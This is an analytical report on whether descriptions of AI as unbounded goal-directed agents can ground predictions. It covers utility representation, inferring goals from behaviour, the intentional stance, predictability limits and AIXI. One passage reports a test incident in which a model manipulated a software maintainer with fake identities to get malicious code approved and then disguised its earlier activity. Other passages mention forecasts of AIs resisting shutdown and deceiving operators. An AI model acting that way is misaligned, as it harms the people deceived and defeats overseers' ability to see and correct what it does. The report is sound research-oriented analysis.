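# Whether a concept of unbounded agency can ground predictions about advanced AI systems

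## What unbounded agency means, and what counts as a prediction

Arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that an advanced AI will be a general agent that has purposes, understands the world and will do whatever serves its purposes. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, observe that people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI commonly assume this, and that these people use "general agent" to mean an agent that can act in many different contexts. The idea also appears in work on how AI systems solve problems, such as the working paper *Agency in humans and AI* (2026), which counts the capacity to identify and start plans and sub-goals among the requirements for problem-solving.

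Such descriptions attribute purposes and understanding to a system and mention no limits. "Unbounded agency" is a convenient name for what they share. It is unclear what anyone can predict from them. Two people may accept the sentence above, yet one may expect the AI to resist a shutdown, gather money and deceive its operators, while the other expects a diligent assistant. Whether the sentence supports either expectation depends on what "agent" and "unbounded" mean, and on what it takes to derive a prediction from a description.

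### Agents, goals and beliefs

In this report, an agent is a system that someone describes as choosing its actions because, given its beliefs, they serve its goals. Jebari and Lundborg repeat a common metaphor in which beliefs are a map and desires are the destinations. A better map makes the journey easier but doesn't provide a destination. A final goal is something the agent values for its own sake. Agents differ in how general they are. Jebari and Lundborg describe a thermostat as a very specialised agent and a dog as a general one.

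Suppose a woman about to cycle to work is deciding whether to pack a raincoat. Her final goal is a comfortable ride, and the coat is only a means to it. She believes the chance of rain is 30 percent. She rates a dry ride without the coat at 10, a dry ride with the coat in her bag at 8, a wet ride with the coat at 7 and a wet ride without it at 0. These ratings are her utility function. Packing the coat gives her an average of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.7, and leaving it gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0. These averages are expected utilities, and an expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest one, so she packs the coat. If she thought the chance of rain was 10 percent, packing the coat would give 7.9 and leaving it 9.0, so she would leave it at home. Her policy is her rule for every forecast, which is to pack the coat whenever the chance of rain is above two in nine, about 22 percent.

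Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the general form for an agent that acts many times over. A history *h* is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a policy π(*a* | *h*) gives the probability of each action *a* after each history. The agent also has a world-model, an account of which observations each state of the world produces and of how actions change that state. Policy and world-model together fix a probability *Q*π(τ) for every complete course of events τ. The expected utility maximiser then picks

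π* ∈ arg max over π of E[*u*(τ)], with τ drawn from *Q*π,

which is the policy with the highest average utility over the futures that the agent expects it to bring about. The average uses the agent's own beliefs, and these can be wrong. Levine's example is a pizza drone with a friendly goal and a map that mislabels a highway as the delivery point. It sets the pizza down in traffic. Anyone who wants to predict the drone needs both the goal and the map.

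Researchers agree on much less about agency than the vocabulary above suggests. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) surveys accounts that require mental states such as beliefs and desires, accounts that place agency on a spectrum of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and enactivist accounts, which ground agency in the organisation of living things and imply that current language models are not agents. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) object that broad formal definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents, and that many of the defining properties are hard to measure. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) report broad agreement that agency involves more than maximising expected utility, and treat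 it as a matter of degree. The definition above deliberately covers only how someone describes a system, so one can ask what the description predicts without first settling whether the system really has goals.

### Three senses of "unbounded"

The phrase "unbounded agency" has no single source or agreed definition. Writers use "unbounded" to mean at least three different things, often without distinguishing them.

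In one sense, an unbounded agent is one with unlimited computing power. Levine calls this assumption a serious drawback of the classical picture, because exact belief updates require a great deal of computation and the number of possible futures grows exponentially. An agent with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps faces 10²⁰ sequences of actions. An agent modelled without this problem is an ideal agent. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of an optimally intelligent agent, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rank among the most ambitious characterisations of a general agent. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, classes AIXI among "theoretical impractical agents" and treats physically possible agents separately. A bounded agent, by contrast, is described in the Alignment Forum's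 entry *Bounded agent* as having realistic amounts of computing power and memory, noisy sensors, and an environment too big to simulate in full, with time passing while it deliberates. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, also use "bounded" to mean limited in resources.

An agent with unlimited computing power can have a limited goal. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect chess player that searches every legal line of play to its end. No physical computer could run it, but its goal concerns only the result of one finite game.

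Other writers apply "unbounded" to the agent's goal, meaning that the agent can always serve the goal further and never finishes. Jebari and Lundborg imagine "Iron Ore AI", a machine with the goal of producing pig iron from iron ore, very few beliefs and quite limited intelligence. Its goal is unbounded because there is always more pig iron to make, even though the machine is weak, at least at first. In the forum post *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, an agent without this feature is called "restrained", which means that it does not pursue scope-sensitive goals, roughly those that a larger scale always serves better. A "bounded utility function" in the mathematical sense can still represent an unbounded goal. If *n* tonnes of pig iron have the utility *n*/(*n* + 1), the utility never reaches 1, yet every further tonne adds a little.

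The remaining sense concerns the description of a system rather than the system itself. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling program, and the seller calls it an agent that understands the ward and works to keep waiting times short. The program has little computing power and compares at most 500 rosters a night. It has no data on other wards, and it finishes its goal each evening when it has produced the next day's roster. Because the seller mentioned none of this, the description is of an agent with unstated limits. The sentence at the start of this section also describes one, since "understands the world" could cover anything from a ward's rosters to the whole of physics.

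The absence of a stated limit does not show that there is no limit. A result proved for ideal agents does not automatically hold for a weak machine with an open-ended goal, and a forecaster can learn little about the scheduling program from either case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the related point that forecasters need to know how narrow or general an agent is before they can reasonably forecast its impact. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "unbounded" even more loosely, to describe optimisation that nobody can interrupt.

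### A test for prediction

From here on, a description counts as predicting an event only if the event is more or less probable given the description than without it.

Suppose an AI system has a 0.6 probability of asking its operators for more computing time partway through a long task, whether or not it is a purposeful general agent. Then describing it as such an agent doesn't help predict the request, and a request is no evidence for the description. Now suppose the probability is 0.9 if the system is a purposeful general agent and 0.3 if it isn't. A request then favours the description by three to one. Someone who had thought the description 50 percent likely should now think it 75 percent likely, and someone who had given it 10 percent should now give it 25. If the system never asks, the evidence is seven to one against the description, because the probability of no request is 0.1 if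 the description is true and 0.7 if it is false.

Statisticians and philosophers call the principle behind this the law of likelihood. As James Hawthorne explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, only the ratio of the probabilities matters, not their size, so 0.009 against 0.003 is also three to one. An event can therefore support a description that made it improbable, if the alternative made it even less probable. The classical school of statistics rejects the law. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts that Ian Hacking, the philosopher the law is often named after, later doubted that a given ratio means the same amount of evidence in every application. The test relies mostly on the least contentious part of the law, that equal probabilities give no support either way.

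*Breaking the Law! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, points out that such a test is easy to pass after the event, because enough searching will turn up some hypothesis that fits the data impressively. With agents, no search is needed. Whatever a system has just done, an observer can propose that its goal was to do exactly that, which gives the observed action a probability of 1. So the description and its probabilities have to be written down before the event.

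A harder problem is that "a general agent with purposes" may not give an event any definite probability. Hawthorne distinguishes a simple statistical hypothesis, such as "the chance of heads is precisely 0.65", from a composite one, such as "the chance of heads is greater than 0.65". A composite hypothesis is a set of simple ones, and it gives the data a probability only after someone assigns a weight to each. The bare description of an agent is also composite, with one member for each set of goals, beliefs and limits the agent might have. If half the weight falls on goals that make the request for computing time 0.9 probable, and half on goals that make it 0.3 probable, the average is 0.6. If the probability without the description is also 0.6, the description predicts nothing, even though each specific version would predict something. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, the average becomes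 0.78. Anyone who forecasts from the bare description is relying on some such weighting, usually without writing it down.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines two degrees of predictability by which options an observer can rule out. It assumes that an agent picks the best option according to its internal model of the world, and that the observer knows only the agent's past behaviour and its results. The agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if at least one option is suboptimal under every internal model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all options but one.

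Their medical example shows how little may be excluded. An AI chooses between treatments A and B, knows exactly how each works in its present patients, and picks whichever has the higher average score. It then receives patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set value. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything anyone has observed. On one of them B is better for the new patients, with an average score of 0.8 against 0.2. On the other A is better, by 0.8 against 0.4. The observer knows this agent's purpose and takes its competence for granted, and still cannot exclude either treatment. (Exclusion tends to be easier when the new condition was already common among the earlier patients.)

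A fuller description of an agent can support much better predictions. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that reach a specified level of performance on a specified range of goals. They can extract an approximate model of the environment from such an agent's policy, and the model becomes more accurate as the agent's performance rises or its goals become more complex.

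### Abilities, tendencies, outcomes and incentives

It also matters whether a forecast is about what a system can do, how often it does it, or what effect that has. A system may be able to do something but rarely do it, or may do it often without any effect.

Fourie recounts an incident reported by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute from a cyber-security test of Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model researched the human maintainers of some software, created several fake identities, tried to manipulate a maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This is good evidence of ability but much weaker evidence of a tendency, since one episode doesn't show how often the model would act this way in ordinary use or under other instructions. Fourie calls such evidence anecdotal. The results of the behaviour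 are a separate question, and would depend on the maintainer as much as on the model.

Forecasters can also predict ability without a concept of agency. Levine describes the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On a suite of software tasks, the time horizon had risen to about sixteen hours by May 2026. Measuring it requires no view on what a goal or a belief is. A forecaster can extend that trend to make a prediction without describing the system as an agent, so such a description has to improve on that prediction.

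An agent has an incentive to do something if doing it would serve its goals better than not doing it. An incentive alone is not a prediction that the agent will do it. The cyclist may have an incentive to compare three weather forecasts every morning and never do it. To act on an incentive, an agent has to notice the option, be able to carry it out, and choose it over the alternatives. If these steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, each given the ones before, the probability that the agent acts on the incentive is 0.2.

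With AI systems, it can be unclear which goals the incentive should serve. Engineers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which scores a system's actions with a numerical reward. Levine warns that a trained system often does not adopt this reward as its effective utility function, especially when the conditions of use differ from those of training. So a claim that an AI "would have reason to" avoid a shutdown depends on a goal that someone still has to establish, and then on the AI noticing the option, being able to take it and choosing it.

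## Why purposes and beliefs alone fit any behaviour

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. So if "it has purposes and acts on them" means only that a system maximises some utility function, the description fits every behaviour and gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

### A utility function for every policy

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history the policy can produce and 0 to every other history. The policy then scores 1 for certain, and no policy can average more than 1.

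Suppose a machine with one button acts twice, each time either pressing the button or waiting. There are four possible histories: press-press, press-wait, wait-press and wait-wait. If the machine presses and then waits, its behaviour is optimal under a utility function that gives 1 to press-wait and 0 to the other histories. Waiting twice is likewise optimal under a function that gives 1 to wait-wait and 0 to the rest.

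The same method works when the machine reacts to what it observes. Suppose a lamp turns green or red with equal probability between the two actions, so there are now eight possible histories. A machine that presses, then presses again on green and waits on red, can produce only press-green-press and press-red-wait, so these two get a utility of 1 and the other six get 0. The machine scores 1 whatever the colour. If it chose differently on one colour, it would average 0.5, and if it started by waiting, it would score 0.

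A machine that tosses a coin before each action can produce all four of the original histories, so the function assigns 1 to all of them. The machine still maximises the function, but only because every policy does.

All this depends on letting utility vary with every detail of a history. Suppose it may depend only on how often the machine presses. The machine with the lamp presses twice on green and once on red. A machine with the colours swapped has the same chance of pressing twice and the same chance of pressing once, so no utility function of this kind can rank one above the other. Claims about goals start to exclude behaviour once someone limits what the goals can be about. (This also matters for coherence arguments, which try to show that capable agents will act on one consistent set of preferences. Every fixed policy passes that test if the preferences may concern whole histories.)

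An example illustrates the claim that a description which fits everything predicts nothing. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the machine without the lamp maximises one of the four functions that single out a history, and she gives each a probability of 0.25. She therefore expects a press at the first step with probability 0.5. If the machine presses, the functions for press-press and press-wait remain, and they are still equally likely. The probability of a second press is then 0.5, the same as before she watched the first step, so the observation has taught her nothing about the second.

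She could instead give 40 percent each to press-press and wait-wait and 10 percent each to press-wait and wait-press. Then after one press, the probability of another is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The prediction comes from her weights, as it did with the earlier request for computing time. Arguments about convergent subgoals are meant to show that most reasonable weightings lead to similar predictions about some actions.

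So the argument succeeds against the bare claim that a system maximises something. People who call a dog purposeful usually mean more than that, which raises the question of what they must add to the bare claim.

### Trading beliefs against goals

Beliefs give an observer a second way to make a description fit. If the cyclist in the raincoat example rates a wet ride without the coat at *w* instead of 0, and her other ratings stay the same, she packs the coat whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 2/(9 − *w*).

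One morning an observer sees her pack the coat. Perhaps she thinks rain is 30 percent likely and rates getting wet at 0. Perhaps she hardly minds getting wet and rates it at 5, but thinks rain is 60 percent likely, which is above her threshold of 50 percent. Or perhaps she thinks the chance of rain is only 5 percent, but hates getting wet so much that she rates it at −41, which puts her threshold at 4 percent. She might even want to get wet and believe that carrying a coat brings on rain.

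Now suppose the observer knows that the true chance is 30 percent and assumes that she knows it too. Packing the coat then shows that *w* is below about 2.3. The observer can exclude the cyclist who hardly minds getting wet, but not the one who rates it at −41. Observing her on more mornings can narrow the range. If she packs the coat when the chance is 23 percent and leaves it when the chance is 22 percent, *w* must be close to 0.

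An agent's beliefs can also be inferred from its behaviour if its goal is known. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden factor decides which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of that factor until the agent switches treatments. At that point the two treatments must be equally good by the agent's estimates, which gives an equation for those estimates. Richens and Everitt used this idea to prove that an experimenter who knows an agent's utility function can extract an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent, provided it does nearly as well as possible across a large family of such changes. Levine notes that when neither the goal nor the beliefs are known, many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour.

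So assuming that a system understands the world rules out every explanation that relies on a mistake. It doesn't rule out the construction with the button, because that machine never had a false belief. The observer could identify the cyclist's preferences only by also assuming that they concern coats and getting wet. If she might value packing a coat on some mornings for its own sake, any record of her mornings fits some set of preferences.

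### Separating goals from rationality

Real agents also make mistakes in pursuing their goals, which adds another unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer can work out what a person wants without knowing how rational the person is. They represent the person by a reward function, which contains the goals, and a "planner", which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy.

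Their observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so it can already predict everything the person will do there. Even so, it can't rule out any reward function, because for every policy and every reward function there is a planner that maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy.

A natural response is that this planner is a cheat, and that one should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward function. They then describe some very simple pairs:

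- a planner that ignores the reward function, paired with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward function.

Anyone who has the policy can write down each of these absurd pairs with a few extra lines of code. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function gives back the policy. So the absurd pairs are about as short as any explanation can be. A sensible account of the person is probably longer, since it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social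 security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Simplicity also fails to separate a goal from its opposite. Suppose a chess player wants to win and plays well. Her moves equally fit the description that she wants to lose but is so confused that she always picks the worst move for that goal. This second description takes only a little more code than the first.

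A weak point in the proof is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this would not be a reasonable language, but they admit that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means here. Their claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by informal arguments, for example that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. They do not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as a likely goal or a reasonable mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and argue that an observer has to start with them because they can't be learned from behaviour alone.

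The observer could predict the person from the start without knowing how to separate her goals from her planner, but the split matters when the planner changes. Suppose one chess player wants to win, and another wants to lose but always gets it backwards. If both learn to think more clearly, the first will win more and the second will start losing. Forecasts about advanced AI often take the goals of an existing system and add more ability, so they depend on this split, which behaviour does not reveal.

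### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that people can describe almost anything as having beliefs and desires, and asks when it is useful to do so. *Would the Trees Dim the Lights?* (2023) dates the idea to 1971. In what Dennett calls the physical stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour from its physical structure. In the design stance, the observer relies on how the system is meant to work, as when a passenger expects a car to slow down because the driver pressed the brake. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. According to *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), the intentional stance leads to more wrong predictions than the other two but takes far less effort.

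On this view, describing a system in terms of purposes and beliefs is justified when it predicts behaviour better than rival descriptions do. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) states the condition as an improvement on the predictions of the physical stance. Meeting this condition takes much more than attributing some purposes and beliefs to the system. The observer has to name a particular goal, attribute the beliefs a sensible agent would have in that situation, assume competence, and then compare the resulting predictions with those of a rival description.

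A chess program passes this test easily. Suppose it has thirty legal moves and one of them is checkmate. If we assume that the program wants to win and knows the position, we can predict that move with near certainty, while a blind guess gives it a probability of one in thirty. Someone with the program's code could make the same prediction, but only by working through an enormous number of calculations.

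Describing a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing it is at 18 lets us predict that the heating will come on. The rule "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" gives the same prediction and is no harder to use. The predictions differ in an example from Levine, where someone wires the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room is below 20 degrees, an agent that wanted 20 degrees and understood its situation would turn the air conditioner off. The thermostat keeps it running as the room gets colder, as the simple rule predicts.

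A forecaster can use Dennett's test without deciding whether a thermostat is really an agent or, as some writers cited in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) hold, only behaves as if it were one. The test doesn't include a way to score competing descriptions, and several researchers have since tried to develop a quantitative one.

### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour by calculating how probable each is. One treats the system as a "device", a rule that maps inputs to outputs. The other treats it as an "agent", which has a goal and usually picks the best action for it. The calculation starts with a probability of one half for each kind, works out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and updates by Bayes's rule.

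One test of this used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its moves could be explained as those of a device, which reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, or as those of an agent, which wants one of the four balloons and makes occasional errors. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. They favoured the agent explanation by roughly 900 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon, and by almost 100,000 to one when it took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, though an onlooker might easily say it wanted to avoid walls.

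Inventing a goal to fit the behaviour gives no advantage in this comparison. The agents have only four possible goals, and a triangle that runs in circles serves none of them well. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that allows any computable goal but halves a goal's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. A utility function that lists what the triangle did is about as long as the device's rule, so treating that list as a goal doesn't improve on the device explanation.

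Whether the device or the agent explanation wins depends on which kinds of agents the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If agents can never change their goal, the device explanation wins easily. If they can occasionally change it, the agent explanation of the same path wins by an even larger margin.

Both explanations can also be bad. For a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave the device explanation a probability of 92 percent, even though that explanation predicted the moves slightly worse than giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter every time. The calculation only compares the two kinds of explanation, so a high probability for one doesn't show that it is good.

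Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat informally and treat it as a borderline case, because the rule and the goal take about equally long to state. They also discuss the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. That network is purely reactive and doesn't search ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The same reasoning favours the agent description for a strong chess program, even one that never looks a move ahead.

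*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more basic objection: it questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in this way even in principle. The comparison needs well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start, and a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but drop the device. They choose a utility function and ask how much better it predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. They don't assume that the system succeeds, since a clumsy agent can still have a goal. For every level of average utility that some policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. These policies represent imaginary agents, from hopeless to perfect, that have the goal and no other habits.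 The score is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting agent minus that of guessing, both measured in natural logarithms.

In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting imaginary agent does the same. The average logarithm of the probability this agent assigns to the mouse's choice is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options.

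A working thermostat gets the maximum score on this test. At each reading it has two options and always takes the one that brings the room closer to 20 degrees, so it scores 0.69 each time. A simple rule would predict its behaviour just as well, but that doesn't lower the score, which compares the goal only with guessing. A chess program that finds the single best of thirty moves scores ln 30, about 3.4, on that move. Five thermostat readings add up to slightly more. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is not random, so it grows with the number of decisions and options and doesn't measure how sophisticated the goal is.

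The measure also doesn't distinguish a program that tries to win from one that tries just as hard to lose. Both get the same score for the goal of winning. MacDermott and colleagues mention adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance, which would separate the two, but they don't adopt it. They also extend the measure to cases where the observer doesn't know the utility function and tries a class of them. If that class included every possible function of a history, each fixed policy would get the maximum score, by the same construction as for the machine with the button. The measure is therefore informative only if someone limits the class beforehand.

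Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise further objections. In a maze with no cheese, every mouse scores 0 for wanting cheese, the highest score possible there, whether or not it wants any. That seems a mild problem, as nobody could learn much about a mouse's taste for cheese in such a maze. Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same run through the maze, but they may predict different behaviour once somebody swaps the cheese for something else. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

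Several combinations of goals and beliefs can fit past behaviour equally well but lead to different predictions about the next case, so a good fit may not be enough for a forecaster.

### How much past behaviour rules out

Bellot and colleagues work out exactly how much disagreement remains for an agent that meets some strong assumptions. They represent the agent's beliefs by a causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes, some of them unobserved. Such a model also implies what would happen if somebody fixed a variable from outside. As before, the agent takes the option that is best according to its model. The observer can see the utility of each result, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each option are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. This makes precise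 the idea that the agent understands the world, but only for that environment.

The calculation uses the preference gap, which Bellot and colleagues define as the average utility the agent expects from one option minus the average it expects from a second. The observer doesn't know the agent's model, so the gap can take a different value for each model that fits the observations. If the lowest of these values is above zero, the observer can rule out the second option, which is enough for weak predictability.

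The medical AI from earlier shows where the range comes from. Among its previous patients, 40 percent already had the blood pressure at which the second drug holds new patients. B worked for all of them, and A worked for half of them. Nobody knows how the other 60 percent would have done at that blood pressure, so the AI may believe anything about them. In the worst case for B, it works for only the known 40 percent, while A works for its known 20 percent and all of the other 60, a total of 80 percent. The gap between B and A is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for A, it works for only 20 percent and B works for everyone, so the gap between A and B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both lowest values are below zero, so the observer could exclude neither treatment.

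In general, if somebody fixes a variable *Z* at the value *z* and the outcome *Y* is either 1 (success) or 0, the observer can rule out option *d*\* exactly when some other option *d* satisfies

*P*d(*Y* = 1, *z*) > *P*d\*(*Y* = 1, *z*) + 1 − *P*d\*(*z*).

The left side is the worst case for *d* and the right side the best case for *d*\*. Everything in the formula comes from past observations. By this formula, the observer could rule out the medical AI choosing treatment A if more than two thirds of the earlier patients had the set value and the success rates among those patients stayed the same as before. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range.

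So far the observer and the AI both know what has changed. Bellot and colleagues also consider an under-specified change, in which the AI learns that something about blood pressure works differently at a new hospital, but not what. They prove that the observer then can't rule out any of the AI's options, however long the record of past behaviour. The gap between any two options can be as low as −1, the lowest possible value. A chess program would be in a similar position if it learned that one rule had changed, but not which one. Its goal of winning and its perfect knowledge of ordinary chess wouldn't determine its next move.

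A little information about the new situation can help. Suppose the AI moves to a population of older patients, and everyone knows that 90 percent of them have the higher blood pressure, but no one knows why. For patients with that blood pressure, the gap between B and A can't be lower than −0.55, which is a tighter limit than −1. But the gap between A and B can still be −1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

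These results assume that the AI chooses ideally and has correct beliefs about familiar cases. Bellot and colleagues also relax both assumptions. In their illustration, if the AI's beliefs about its previous patients may be slightly off, the lowest value falls from −0.4 to −0.55 for the first gap and from −0.8 to −0.88 for the second. If the AI only notices differences above a certain size, the observer can rule out an option only when it is worse by more than that amount.

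They also allow for an AI whose goal differs from the score that the observer can see. Suppose the AI cares about its own idea of a patient's health, and when the recorded result is good, it agrees at least 90 percent of the time. The lowest values are then −0.64 and −0.82, so past behaviour still partly constrains what the AI will do with the new patients. If there is no known connection between the recorded result and what the AI values, both lowest values fall to −1 and past behaviour no longer constrains it.

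## Agents with unlimited computing power

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal or beliefs often can't predict what it will do. A theorist can avoid this problem by inventing an agent and specifying everything about it. Marcus Hutter did this with AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier. He specified its goal and starting beliefs, and gave it as much computing power as it needs. If unlimited computing power makes an agent's behaviour predictable from its description, AIXI's behaviour should be predictable.

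### The definition of AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a*ₖ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₖ and a numerical reward *r*ₖ. The interaction ends after *m* cycles, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward. An agent that knew how the environment worked could check every course of action in advance and choose the best. Hutter's agent, AIXI, lacks this knowledge and assumes only that some computer program generates the environment.

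The whole agent fits on one line, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] · Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The round brackets after each maximum or sum show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, taking the agent's actions as input and returning observations and rewards. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program counts only if it reproduces everything the agent has observed so far. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and every extra bit halves its weight, which makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations. The square brackets contain the reward still to come.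 The alternating sums and maxima mean that the agent averages over what the environment might return and assumes that it will take the best action at each later cycle, given what it has observed by then. The arg max gives the action to take now.

AIXI is an expected utility maximiser whose utility is total reward and whose beliefs favour short programs. A user still has to choose *m*, *U* and the sets of possible actions and observations.

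Suppose AIXI has two buttons, and only two programs fit its history so far. Both programs predict a reward of 0.4 for the left button. For the right button, program A predicts a reward of 0 and program B predicts a reward of 1. A is 10 bits long and B is 12, so their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², a ratio of four to one. AIXI therefore gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2.

In its last cycle, AIXI expects 0.4 from the left button and 0.2 from the right, so it presses left. With three cycles to go, pressing left throughout gives 1.2. Pressing right once reveals which program is correct. If it is B, AIXI can keep pressing right for a total of 3. If it is A, AIXI gets nothing for that press, then switches to the left button and gets 0.4 for each of the other two, for a total of 0.8. The expected total is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.24, so AIXI tries the right button without needing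 a separate rule for exploration. If B were ten bits longer than A instead of two, AIXI would try the right button only with at least 683 cycles to go.

AIXI weighs infinitely many programs, and no computer can compute it exactly, however long it runs. Hutter also describes a finite version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. Its computing time is of the order of *t* · 2ˡ. For *l* = 1,000, or about 125 typed characters, 2ˡ has 302 digits.

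### Why study a program nobody can run

Unbounded analysis means working out how a program would behave on an impossibly large computer. Its advocates often illustrate it with chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person must be hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the last.

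Shannon showed in 1950 that a machine could in principle play perfect chess by searching every possible game, a possibility Poe had missed. The tree of possible games is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon then described imperfect methods that a real computer could use, such as searching a smaller tree and counting the pieces at the end of each line. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This required several more ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move.

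The case for unbounded analysis is that anyone who can't write a program for a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem requires. When Poe argued that no machine could play chess, he lacked the idea of a search tree, and more gears would not have helped. Hutter adds that unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely enough. He offers AIXI as a possible definition of the problem of AI. Arbital's *AIXI*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia on AI alignment, compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but has to be understood before anything more complicated.

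The method's advocates also warn about its pitfalls. Some mistakes go unnoticed because nobody can run the program. A convenient assumption can also remove the hard part of the problem. For example, a theorist asking how an agent could trust a successor it builds might assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. This answers the question at once, but it requires the agent to be larger than its successor, and the interesting case is a successor at least as capable as the agent. A theorist can also hide the difficulty in an undefined term, for example by proposing that a chess program always choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and giving this quantity a Greek letter, without any idea how to compute it. Advocates suggest that a paper that was very easy to write may have one of these faults.

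The phrase "understands the world", common in descriptions of advanced AI, can hide a difficulty in much the same way. AIXI at least replaces it with something definite. But the history of chess also shows that a definite solution can leave much unanswered. Nobody could have worked out from Shannon's exhaustive search when a computer would beat the world champion, or how it would play.

### What AIXI would do

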